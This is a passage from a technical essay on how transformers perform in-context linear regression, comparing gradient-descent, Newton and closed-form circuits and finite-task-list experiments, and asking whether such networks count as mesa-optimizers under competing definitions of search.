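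More recent theory suggests that softmax attention suits a different loss. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) studies classification, where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. It uses the exponential loss, the average of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) over the examples, which is small when w classifies them correctly. The constructed network keeps w in its state, and each softmax layer takes exactly one step of normalized gradient descent on this loss.

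The reason for the exact match is short enough to give here. The slope of the exponential loss, divided by the loss itself, is

−Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−yⱼ w·xⱼ)

The numbers aᵢ are positive, sum to 1, and have exactly the form of softmax weights. At w = 0 all examples have equal weight, and at later steps the examples that w classifies badly get more weight. The denominator equals the loss times the number of examples, so a softmax layer of this kind, unlike the linear construction, computes the value of its loss in the course of computing the next step. But the network uses this value only to scale its step, not to compare one w with another.

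Zhang and Cao also show that training can produce such a layer. They train one layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent, then apply the layer repeatedly. This performs normalized gradient descent, although the steps it learned from were not normalized, so here too the architecture shapes the algorithm. But because they trained the layer on gradient steps, the experiment cannot show whether a network trained only to predict labels would find the same method.

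### A second-order alternative

Methods other than gradient descent can also improve a guess from layer to layer. Mahankali and colleagues note that Giannou and co-authors (2023) described how transformers can represent Newton's algorithm for inverting a matrix. The algorithm starts with a guess M for the inverse of A = XᵀX + λI and repeatedly replaces it with 2M − MAM. Multiplying M by Xᵀy then gives an estimate of w.

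In the running example, A = 6 and Xᵀy = 8. The guesses for the inverse start at M = 0.1 and continue with 0.14, 0.162 and 0.1666. The table compares the resulting estimates of w with those from gradient descent using a step size of 0.1.

| Estimate | Gradient descent on L/2 | Gradient descent on J/2 | Newton's algorithm for the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
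| Third | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Fourth | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Limit | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Newton's third estimate is the same as the fourth from gradient descent on J/2 because, when M starts as the step size times the identity matrix, Newton's successive estimates equal those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. Gradient descent also reaches 0.80, 1.12 and 1.30, so an investigator who finds these numbers in successive layers has to look at how fast the estimates improve to tell the two methods apart.

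Whether a network runs gradient descent or Newton's algorithm matters for the optimizer reading. Gradient descent uses the targets at every step to improve its estimate of w. Newton's algorithm improves an estimate of a matrix inverse, which depends only on the inputs and λ, so it doesn't need the targets until the end. In a network running it, the estimate would improve from layer to layer, as in a search, but the steps would not be reducing the error on the examples. Newton's algorithm is therefore closer to the closed-form solution, which a later section examines in a smaller network.

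### Whether a hard-wired gradient is an objective

If a network does take gradient steps on L, those who call it a mesa-optimizer can cite the 2019 definition by Hubinger and co-authors. Gradient descent is a standard way to search for elements that score well, L is the score, and the steps take place inside the network. Whether such an objective could ever be dangerous is a separate question.

The main reply is that the linear construction does not meet the requirement that the system explicitly represent its objective. It resembles a program that contains only the formula for a step on the squared error, rather than one that accepts any loss function, calculates its slope and moves downhill. Nothing in the network calculates the slope of an arbitrary function, and there is no place where someone could put another loss and have the rest of the network minimize it, so the network is not retargetable.

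Critics who make this reply add that without such a requirement, every program would be an optimizer, because any program maximizes a score defined to be highest for whatever that program outputs. They argue that calling a system an optimizer is informative only if it means that the system could pursue another objective.

The triviality argument is strongest for one-layer networks, where a single formula produces a single answer and, as shown above, several different losses would produce the same one. The argument is weaker for deeper networks, because L was not invented to fit the network's outputs and gradient descent on L predicts a series of intermediate guesses that get better. Most programs, such as a multiplication table, have no such series.

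Retargetability is also a demanding requirement. Programmers often code the gradient of the squared error by hand and repeat the update step in a loop. Such a script is no more retargetable than the network, but most people would say it minimizes squared error. The critics accept that it is meaningful to say the network implements gradient descent on this loss, but they deny that it contains gradient descent and the loss as separate components.

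Some defenders of the mesa-optimizer reading accepted retargetability as a sensible criterion and asked how to apply it. They asked whether a network would qualify if the prompt could switch its objective between squared error, absolute error and the largest single error, or if no prompt could switch it but changing one internal parameter could. They also asked how much of a circuit one can change before it becomes a new circuit rather than the old one with a new objective. They suspected that there is no sharp cutoff, as with "agent" and other terms in the field.

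The linear construction makes this more concrete. Consider a loss that adds up some function of the error on each example. A gradient step on it has the same form as before, except that the layer must apply the slope of that function to each remaining error before adding up:

yᵢ ← yᵢ − η Σⱼ g(yⱼ) (xⱼ·xᵢ)

For half the squared error, g(y) = y. For absolute error, g(y) is the sign of y, +1 or −1. The rest of the layer stays the same, so g specifies the objective. With squared error, g returns its input unchanged, so a linear layer has no component for g and therefore none that represents the objective.

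Retargeting the network to absolute error would require inserting a nonlinear function at the same point in every layer. With enough small steps, its answer on the running example would then move from 1.60 to 1.50. This small change would leave the comparison of inputs and the rewriting of targets intact. Minimizing the largest single error would lead to 1.67, but it requires a larger change because the layer would first have to compare the errors and find the largest. Reversing the sign of η is a smaller change that adds nothing to the network. It makes the network maximize the squared error instead of minimizing it, so w goes from 0 to −0.80 to −2.00 and on without limit.

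Retargetability therefore comes in degrees. The linear construction has very little, since changing its existing numbers can make it minimize only a few objectives, and a network with an adjustable g would have more. This suggests changing a small part of a trained network and checking, on prompts not used to choose the change, whether its answers move to the minimum of a different loss. The comparisons of losses and sensitivities cannot replace this experiment.

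### Gradient descent as an affordable approximation

The Bayesian reading is also compatible with gradient steps. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) compared transformers with the Bayesian prediction on many kinds of task and found that large enough networks often come close to it. They propose that networks too small to do so may still be performing approximate Bayesian inference, a hypothesis they base on known links between Bayesian inference and gradient-based optimization. For example, Khan and Rue derive gradient descent from Zellner's objective by restricting the candidate distributions.

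The running example shows why gradient steps might be good enough for a network with few layers. Guessing w = 0 has an expected squared error of 1.94 under the posterior. Three gradient steps from there give guesses of 0.80, 1.12 and 1.25, which lower the error to 0.45, 0.21 and 0.17. The last value is almost the minimum. Most of the improvement comes from the first two steps, and no step requires a matrix inverse.

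The proof by Mahankali and colleagues supports the proposal in the simplest case, since one gradient step is the closest a single linear layer can get to the posterior mean. The noise in the training tasks also affects this step as a Bayesian would expect. The layer has no penalty term, but σ² appears in the denominator of its step size. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 10, the best step size for two examples and one weight falls from 0.20 to 0.07, and the estimate on the running data falls from 1.60 to 0.57. The ridge estimate with the matching penalty falls from 1.33 to 0.53. The layer thus encodes the noise level in its step size, and it sums over targets and inputs in the same way at any noise level.

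The proposal remains a hypothesis for deeper and nonlinear networks. It would gain support if adding layers brought the predictions closer to the posterior mean even on tasks where minimizing squared error gives different predictions. Gaussian tasks cannot be used to test this, because the posterior mean also minimizes the penalized squared error.

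## A two-layer network that solves least squares by division

Gradient descent needs several steps partly because it never divides. It approaches a quotient such as 8/6 by repeated multiplication and addition, the operations that linear attention provides. A network that can divide could compute the minimum directly. Most transformers contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues had already used it for the divisions in their hand-built ridge regression. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) looked for this use of layer normalization in trained networks and found it in some of them.

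### The circuit

Hagiwara's tasks have a single input and an intercept, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + ε. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the inputs and outputs in the prompt, V for the average of (xᵢ − x̄)², and C for the average of (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ). V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. The least-squares prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x − x̄)

Hagiwara first built by hand a network that computes this formula. The network has two layers of linear attention and keeps four numbers at each position. It applies layer normalization to each attention layer's output before adding that output to the running state.

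1. The first layer computes x̄ and ȳ and subtracts them everywhere. The last position started with x and a zero in place of the answer, so it now holds x − x̄ and −ȳ.
2. The second layer multiplies these deviations and adds up the products, which gives C and V. It writes C(x − x̄), scaled down by a large factor, next to V and −V.
3. Layer normalization divides all of these by their standard deviation. The term with C is tiny, so the standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, and the division produces (C/V)(x − x̄) up to a known constant.
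4. The network subtracts this from −ȳ, which leaves −ŷ, and the output weight corrects the sign and the scale.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) give x̄ = 1.5, ȳ = 2.5 and C = V = 0.25. The slope is therefore 1 and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.0, which matches the earlier ridge prediction only by coincidence. With a scaling factor of 1,000, the second attention layer outputs 0.25, 0.000265, −0.000265 and −0.25 at the last position. Their standard deviation is 0.177, and dividing by it turns the third number into −0.0015. Adding the −0.0025 already in that entry of the state gives −0.004, and multiplying by −1,000 gives 4.0.

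The circuit can also be described as one step of gradient descent. For lines through the point (x̄, ȳ), a gradient step changes the slope θ to θ + c(C − θV), where c sets the step size. In the linear networks of the previous section, training fixes one c for all prompts. Layer normalization in effect sets c = 1/V for each prompt, so a single step from θ = 0 reaches C/V, which is again Newton's method.

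### What the trained networks did

Hagiwara then trained networks of the same shape, with 408 weights, on prompts of 50 examples. The inputs, intercepts and slopes came from standard normal distributions, and the noise had variance 0.04.

Two choices made a compact closed-form circuit easier to find. The network was trained to match the least-squares prediction rather than a noisy output y, and an ℓ₁ penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the input and output weights pushed unneeded weights toward zero. The choice of target barely affects which function is best. With 50 examples and so little noise, the Bayes-optimal slope is only about 0.08% smaller than the least-squares slope. But the least-squares target gives a less noisy training signal, and a network trained on ordinary outputs might learn a different circuit. Hagiwara leaves that case to future work.

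The second layer's normalization multiplies its input by a factor 1/σ. If a network uses the circuit, this factor should rise and fall with 1/V. Hagiwara trained ten networks, each with new data and new starting weights, and measured this correlation at the last position over 1,000 new prompts. It exceeded 0.9 in only two. The network with the lowest error, 0.00063, had a correlation of about 0.51. All ten predicted well compared with always answering zero, which would give an error of about 2.

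Hagiwara examined one of the two high-correlation networks more closely. A single number in its final state contributed most of the output and correlated at −0.99 with the least-squares prediction. The minus sign agrees with the hand-built circuit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main contributor to an accurate output will resemble the right answer whatever method produced it. The correlation with 1/V is stronger evidence about the method. A more direct test would be to hold the normalization factor at its average value and check whether the slopes show the errors expected from V.

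The circuit did not account for everything in this network either. When Hagiwara set all the other output weights to zero, the predictions were close to the least-squares line but did not match it. One possible reason is that attention in this version also includes the new input and its placeholder zero in the sums. That does little harm with 50 examples, but in the two-example calculation it would give the slope the wrong sign, because even with the correct means, the sum behind C would be −3.25 instead of 0.5.

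A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), removes this problem with a mask that keeps the last position out of the sums. The paper applies the ℓ₁ penalty only to the output weights and again trains ten networks. The table lists each study's networks from lowest to highest error, so the two networks in the same row are matched only by rank.

| Rank by error | Error, first study | Correlation with 1/V | Error, follow-up | Correlation with 1/V |
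|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00063 | 0.51 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.00072 | 0.91 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.00074 | 0.10 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.00088 | 0.60 | 0.000096 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.00092 | 0.54 | 0.000101 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.00105 | 0.93 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.00131 | 0.73 | 0.000114 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.00139 | −0.01 | 0.000269 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.00165 | 0.56 | 0.000307 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.00267 | 0.20 | 0.003176 | 0.22 |

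The mask made most networks about ten times more accurate, but the correlations still vary widely. In the follow-up, the networks ranked second to seventh have almost the same error, while their correlations range from 0.35 to 0.99. Prediction error alone is therefore not enough to tell which of these networks normalize by V in the second layer.

### Could they be taking gradient steps?

The follow-up also compares its best network with gradient descent on the slope. After one step, the best of five step sizes leaves an error of 0.043. After four steps, the error is 0.000061, almost the same as the network's 0.000058. So if the network used gradient descent, it would need about four steps. Hagiwara thinks two layers are too few for four steps, since the first study's construction for two steps uses three layers.

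This argument is reasonable but informal. The three-layer construction shows that three layers are enough for two steps, but it doesn't rule out a smaller network doing the same. Hagiwara also suggests that the networks may have found the closed form because they are so small, and that gradient descent may work better in larger ones.

The comparison also uses prompts on which gradient descent does unusually well. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the slope by 1 − cV. With 50 standard normal inputs, V is usually within 0.4 of 1, so a fixed c = 1 works for nearly every prompt. At V = 1.2, four steps leave only 0.16% of the error. If the inputs were twice as spread out, V would be around 4, and four steps would multiply the error by 81. The hand-built circuit would still give the right slope, because it divides by the prompt's own V. Testing on more spread-out inputs would therefore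 distinguish the two methods far better than average error does, but Hagiwara drew the examples in the test prompts from the training distribution.

### One verdict per network

The ten networks in each study had the same architecture, kind of data and training procedure. Researchers often analyze one trained network and describe what "the transformer" does. Hagiwara's results show that this is risky even for a network with 408 weights. An analysis of only the most accurate network in the first study would have revealed little sign of the circuit.

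However, a low correlation does not prove that a network uses another algorithm. The measurement covers one normalization factor at one position, and a network could divide by V elsewhere or store the same quantities in a different form. For example, Hagiwara notes that a layer that needs the sums of two quantities a and b can work equally well from a and a + b, with slightly different weights.

This happens in the follow-up's best network. Its total output matches the least-squares formula almost perfectly, with fitted coefficients within 0.3% of the correct values. But the most important number in its final state carries only the part of the prediction that varies with the new input, (C/V)x. Most of the constant part comes from the 50 example positions. That number also contains terms that aren't in the formula, such as 0.72·ȳ/V, which the example positions cancel with −0.72·ȳ/V. Hagiwara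 counts this as a less tidy form of the same circuit, which seems fair. Nobody has yet shown whether the low-correlation networks use another untidy version or a different method.

### Is computing the answer directly a search?

If a network does contain the circuit, it computes the line that exactly minimizes the squared error, without trying a series of better lines. Whether that counts as optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on what "search" means, which AI safety researchers disagree about.

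Ivan Vendrov gave a narrow definition of search as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". Gauss–Jordan elimination, the textbook method of solving linear equations by combining rows, can find the least-squares weights because the weights that minimize the squared error satisfy a set of linear equations. It does this without evaluating any candidate, so it would be strange to call it a search in Vendrov's sense. The same applies to Hagiwara's circuit.

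johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, quotes Vendrov's phrase and argues that it misses how people and good algorithms search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't list complete plans and score them. They look for a gap in their calendar, then pick a store near wherever they will be, and each decision rules out a large number of plans at once. On this account, general-purpose search is any process that takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Evaluating consequences is how an observer checks that the process works, and need not happen inside it.

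Critics objected that this definition covers every way of solving problems, even a lookup table. Its defenders replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. In a comment on the post by johnswentworth, Oliver Sourbut noted that the definition seems to include matrix inversion for least squares, which is almost exactly the case of Hagiwara's circuit, unless "a fairly broad range" rules it out. He would call matrix inversion a powerful heuristic instead, because he thinks search requires something that weighs proposals. A person might recognize a least-squares problem, remember matrix inversion, judge that it will work, and apply it. That judgment is part of the search because the person could have rejected the method, for instance if the problem had too many dimensions. In Hagiwara's networks, training has already settled the earlier steps, and only the application of the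 method happens at run time.

The broad definition is harder to apply. Every prompt defines a new loss to minimize, and the circuit handles nearly all of them, so in one sense it solves endlessly many problems. johnswentworth counts a route planner as search, even though it also solves only one kind of problem, with different starting points and destinations. But the circuit can only fit a straight line by squared error, whatever the prompt, and this seems too narrow to be general-purpose search. If so, both definitions exclude the circuit, Vendrov's because it evaluates no candidates and johnswentworth's because it solves too few kinds of problem.

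*Searching for Search* proposes a third definition, under which search narrows a large, usually implicit space of candidates to one solution that meets some criteria. The circuit fits this definition surprisingly well, since the first layer finds the point (x̄, ȳ), which every least-squares line passes through, and the second layer picks one line through that point. But any other way of evaluating the formula would also fit, so the definition is very easy to meet.

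The circuit also weakens the test, used in earlier sections, of whether a guess improves from layer to layer. The answer slot holds 2.5, the average output, after the first layer and 4.0 after the second. The network is only evaluating the two terms of a formula in order, but these values look like the steps of a two-step search.

On the other hand, the circuit does quite well on the requirement that the system represent its objective. For lines through (x̄, ȳ), the squared error is a constant plus n(Vθ² − 2Cθ), where n is the number of examples. The circuit holds both C and V, which determine how the loss depends on the slope, so changing them changes what it minimizes. In the two-example prompt, adding 0.5 to V inside the second layer lowers the slope from 1 to 1/3, the slope that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of θ². This only allows objectives that are quadratic in θ. Even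 so, this network comes closer to holding its loss in an editable form than the linear network that takes gradient steps, although the linear network looks much more like a search.

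## Networks trained on a fixed list of regression tasks

The experiments so far drew a new weight vector for nearly every training prompt, usually from a normal distribution. Researchers can instead draw a list of weight vectors once and build every training prompt from that list. The list becomes the prior, and the Bayes-optimal rule averages over its entries. A general solver would fit any task, whether or not it is on the list, so the two methods give different answers even on ordinary prompts.

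### A list with two entries

Suppose every training prompt uses either w = 0.5 or w = 2, with equal probability, and the noise variance is still 1. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the squared errors of the two candidates are

L(0.5) = 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 and L(2) = 0² + 1² = 1

The likelihood of each candidate is proportional to exp(−L/2), so w = 2 is exp(2.625) ≈ 13.8 times as likely to produce the examples as w = 0.5. The posterior probability of w = 2 is 13.8/14.8 ≈ 0.93, and the posterior mean is 0.93 · 2 + 0.07 · 0.5 ≈ 1.90. For the new input x = 1, the posterior mean gives a prediction of 1.90, while ridge regression predicts 1.33.

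For a longer list w₁, …, w_M, the same calculation gives

ŵ(D) = Σₖ pₖwₖ, with pₖ = exp(−L(wₖ)/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−L(wⱼ)/2σ²)

I will call this rule the list estimator. Its predictions can differ much more from those of ridge regression on other prompts, as the table shows for the two-entry list and the new input x = 1.

| Prompt | List estimator | Ridge regression | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 3) | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
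| Ten copies of (1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| (1, 20) and (2, 30) | 2.00 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

The second prompt is what a task with w = 1 would produce without noise. Since 1 is not on the list, the list estimator converges to the nearest entry, 0.5, and further examples only increase the probability it assigns to that wrong value. On the third prompt, its estimate cannot go above 2.

A prediction of 1.90 still doesn't rule out an optimizer, because every posterior mean minimizes an expected squared error. A program that picked the list entry with the lowest squared error would predict 2.00. Training on a finite list does make it possible to distinguish a rule that depends on the training tasks from one that works without them.

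### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimizers leads to a prediction about such networks. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, he calls a system a direct optimizer if it works out the best response to each problem when the problem arrives, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions beforehand and then only applies it, as in the amortized inference mentioned in the first section.

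According to Millidge, a direct optimizer with unlimited computation would find the best solution to the problem at hand, while an amortized one would find the Bayes-optimal posterior over solutions, given its data. In the two-entry example, a direct minimizer of squared error would predict 1.60 whatever the list contained, and the ideal amortized system would predict 1.90. Millidge also expects extra computation to improve the approximation of the posterior, so more training should move an imperfect amortized system toward 1.90.

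He means the posterior of the training data. According to a footnote in the Conjecture post, the ideal amortized system will give the true solution to a problem a low probability if the data are unlikely to contain it. For a network trained on a finite list of tasks, the ideal is therefore the list estimator, including its failures on new tasks.

Millidge describes mesa-optimization as the case in which training an amortized mapping produces a direct optimizer inside it, because solving each problem afresh is the best way to get the right answer. He mentions linear regression by language models as a possible early example. He is uncertain, and thinks the fixed number of steps in a forward pass makes powerful search difficult inside current networks.

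### The experiment with up to a million tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós et al. (2023) tested what transformers learn from finite lists of regression tasks. Each list contained M weight vectors, one per task, with 8 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each training prompt had up to 16 examples and used one vector from the list, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. The largest list had 2²⁰ vectors, about a million. The transformer had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts, so even with a list of 32,768 vectors, each vector appeared in about 3,900 prompts.

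They compared the network's predictions with those of ridge regression and the list estimator, which they call dMMSE. The list estimator has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest on new tasks from the normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on those tasks was close to that of the list estimator, and it did poorly on new tasks. As the list grows, the list estimator gradually approaches ridge regression, but the transformer got there with far fewer tasks. It then did far better than the list estimator on new tasks, but its error on the training tasks was higher than necessary, even though training rewarded only low error on those tasks.

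Raventós and colleagues then kept each list fixed and trained on two or four times as many prompts. For lists shorter than a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training moved the network's predictions closer to the list estimator. For longer lists, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The threshold was the same whether they used larger batches or more training steps. Networks began to improve on new tasks with lists much shorter than this threshold.

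On new tasks halfway between two training tasks, rescaled to a typical length, the error of a network trained on 32 tasks matched that of the list estimator. A network trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the list estimator but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

The threshold also rose slowly with the dimension of the problem, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 weights and 2¹⁶ for 32. But the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so the network is unlikely to handle a new task by finding a similar one on its list.

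### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it differs from the posterior mean under the training list. But ridge regression is also a posterior mean, under the normal distribution from which they drew the list. The network is therefore Bayesian under the normal prior but not under the list, which is the prior that generated its training prompts.

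Calling a network Bayesian means little if we can choose the prior after seeing its predictions. Here the normal distribution was fixed in advance, and a long list of tasks is good evidence of it. For example, the variance of each weight across 32,768 tasks is typically within about 1% of its true value. A statistician given only the list could reasonably replace the list with a normal distribution, and would then do ridge regression.

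A less interesting explanation is that the network stores the list imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task in the list with a normal distribution centered on it. They chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more tasks in the list, the transformer did better on new tasks than this blurred list estimator. This is evidence against the blurred list as the network's prior, but not against the normal distribution from which the tasks were drawn.

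The first section's argument that training leads toward the posterior mean holds only for networks that reach the lowest possible loss, and these did not. Something other than the training loss must have favored ridge regression.

### Simplicity and training time

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that this other factor is simplicity. They model training as a second level of Bayesian inference, in which the two hypotheses are the list estimator and ridge regression. The network's prediction is then a weighted average,

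prediction = p · (list estimate) + (1 − p) · (ridge estimate)

and the weight p depends on the number of training steps N and on the list:

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the list estimator's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much higher its complexity is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data that each method requires and raise the compressed size to a power β. The list estimator uses the whole list as data, so ΔK grows with M. Only α, β and γ are fitted to the network.

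Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favors ridge regression. As N grows, the loss term can outweigh it and favor the list estimator. A longer list delays this switch because it increases ΔK and shrinks ΔL.

For linear regression, the formula accounts for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions, using three fitted numbers for each group of 11 training runs. The weight p correlates at 0.99 with a direct measure of where the network's predictions lie between the two estimators.

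However, these fits use prompts from training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave prompts from new tasks to future work. Their p is also the same for every prompt at a given stage of training, whereas an exact Bayesian who was unsure which prior was correct would update p on each prompt. With p = 0.5 beforehand, the two versions give similar predictions on the running data, 1.62 with a fixed p and 1.74 with an updated one. If the outputs are multiplied by ten, they become far less likely under the list than under the normal distribution, so the updating Bayesian relies almost entirely on ridge regression and predicts 13.3, while the fixed average gives 7.7. The same prompt could therefore show whether a half-trained network mixes the two predictions in fixed proportions or adjusts the proportions according to which prior better fits the prompt.

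### Networks that learn ridge regression and then lose it

The formula predicts that a network trained on some lists should first do ridge regression and later stop. Panwar and colleagues had already seen networks get better at new tasks during training and then worse again. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a transformer with 2 layers and 2.65 million parameters, on tasks with 8 weights and up to 16 examples.

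The networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then turned toward the list estimator. Those trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended between the two, and those trained on at least 362 went to ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. These numbers are far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but Carroll and colleagues used a different network and noise level, and they looked at where training ended, not at the effect of additional training.

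Their explanation also weighs loss against complexity, but it measures complexity inside the trained network. It uses a result from Bayesian statistics: given n data points, the posterior over network weights approximately favors the solution with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · log n

The local learning coefficient, λ, acts as an effective number of parameters. Carroll and colleagues estimate it from how much the loss rises when they change the weights slightly. Because the loss is multiplied by n and λ by log n, which grows more slowly, a simple solution can be preferred at first and a more accurate one later. As an invented example, suppose the list estimator's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 50. The preference then switches to the list estimator at about 55,000 data points. Halving the difference in loss, as a longer list might, moves the switch to about 117,000.

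The measurements partly support this account. In networks that ended near the list estimator, λ rose with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge regression at about the list lengths where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. But λ stopped rising once the list exceeded 32 tasks, which the theory did not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have fully learned the list estimator. They also claim only a qualitative resemblance to the theory, because it describes Bayesian inference over weights and the networks were trained by gradient descent.

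### Does the list always win eventually?

On either account, a network trained long enough on a finite list should switch to the list estimator, because that estimator always has a slightly lower training loss. But Carroll and colleagues did not see this switch when the list was long. They give limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, but do not choose among them.

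Wurgaft and colleagues think the turn toward the list estimator is happening, but slowly. In networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks, the predictions moved closer to both estimators during training, but faster toward the list estimator. They say this refutes the claim that, above the threshold, more training only makes the network more like ridge regression. The result does show that distance to ridge regression alone is not enough to tell where a network is heading. But 512 tasks is far fewer than 32,768, and some of their networks leveled off before reaching the list estimator. In their formula, the time to the switch also approaches infinity as the difference in loss approaches zero. It is still unknown whether a network above the original threshold would ever turn back.

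The evidence on capacity is mixed. When Raventós and colleagues increased the size of the network's internal vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers, the threshold did not change. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights during training, consistently lowered the threshold. A bias toward simple solutions explains both results better than a lack of storage does. But when Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers to predict draws from urns of colored balls, networks with wider intermediate layers memorized more. In their model, this corresponds to a weaker penalty on complexity, so capacity and simplicity may be hard to separate.

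There may also be a hard limit on memorization. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies networks trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends on recent ones. With more than about 256 training chains, the networks could memorize only some of them. Extrapolating this trend suggests that with more than about 5,000 chains, they would memorize none. The paper hypothesizes that above a critical number of tasks, a network never switches to memorization. If regression networks behave the same way, simplicity and training time would explain why they learn ridge regression first, and limited capacity would explain why some keep using it.

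### A solver or a broader prior

One interpretation of the threshold is that training on enough tasks produces a solver, which handles tasks outside the training list and uses a procedure that no longer depends on that list. The complexity argument makes this plausible, because the program for ridge regression stays the same size however many tasks there are. The list estimator for 32,768 tasks has to store 262,144 numbers and weigh every task against the prompt. In Millidge's terms, the least complex amortized mapping would then be one that contains a direct optimizer.

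But the predictions don't establish that the networks use an iterative solver, since a network could also compute the ridge estimate from a closed-form solution, as Hagiwara's circuit does for least squares. None of the three regression studies with finite lists identified the algorithm inside its networks. The solver interpretation needs evidence that an estimate using all the examples improves from layer to layer above the threshold but not below it. Carroll and colleagues' networks would suit this test because the same network does ridge regression at one point in training and stops later. If the ridge phase relies on a solver, the improving estimates should appear during that phase and then disappear or stop affecting the output.

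The other interpretation is that the network remains a learned estimator whose predictions correspond to a broader prior than the list. Such an estimator can handle new tasks without any search. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) supports this with a kernel learner, which combines fixed features of the prompt and learns only how to weight them. As the number of training tasks rises from 24 to 192, the learner improves on unseen tasks and gets worse on the training tasks, a tradeoff that Raventós and colleagues also saw in transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies kernel regression to the finite-list setup of Raventós and colleagues and, as its title indicates, makes a similar case. Success on new tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network is a solver.

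Feder and Urbanke (2026) give more direct evidence that we can predict a transformer's behavior from a prior. In *Learning Source Structure*, they trained one transformer on sequences of coin flips in which the coin's bias was always 0.2 or 0.8, much like a list with two entries. They trained another on biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On 256 predictions for coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

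Feder and Urbanke's test outside the training distribution is more informative. They trained a transformer on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently, then shuffled the symbols so that the values no longer changed independently. A Bayesian predictor that keeps the training prior can never fully adapt to this change. For one version of the test, they calculated that the predictor's extra loss would stay near 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.309 bits for the transformer and 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor. A general solver for Markov chains would have kept improving. But these experiments drew new parameters for each sequence, so they do not test what happens at the threshold.

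I think the broader prior is the safer interpretation for now, mainly because it assumes less and leaves open whether the network uses a solver. To show that the prior helps explain the network's behavior, researchers would need a case in which it predicts something other than ridge regression. Lists drawn from a normal distribution cannot provide one, because above the threshold both interpretations predict the ridge estimate. Researchers could instead use a long list drawn from a non-normal distribution. A network with a broader prior should then match the posterior mean for that distribution, whereas a solver for the penalized squared error would still give the ridge estimate.

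## Priors that are not Gaussian

A Laplace distribution would suit such an experiment. It has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution, so it describes tasks in which most weights are small and a few are large. With scale 1, its density is ½exp(−|w|). If the noise variance is 1, the posterior is highest where

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + |w|

is lowest. Minimizing this sum is called the lasso. It penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of their squared size, and it often sets weights to exactly zero.

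For the single example (1, 1), the lasso answer is 0, because any increase in w from there raises the penalty by more than it lowers the misfit. The posterior also peaks at 0, but about 75% of its probability lies above 0, so its mean is higher, at about 0.50. Ridge regression with the correct prior variance of 2 gives 0.67.

| Example | Lasso | Posterior mean | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
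| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| (1, 5) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 |

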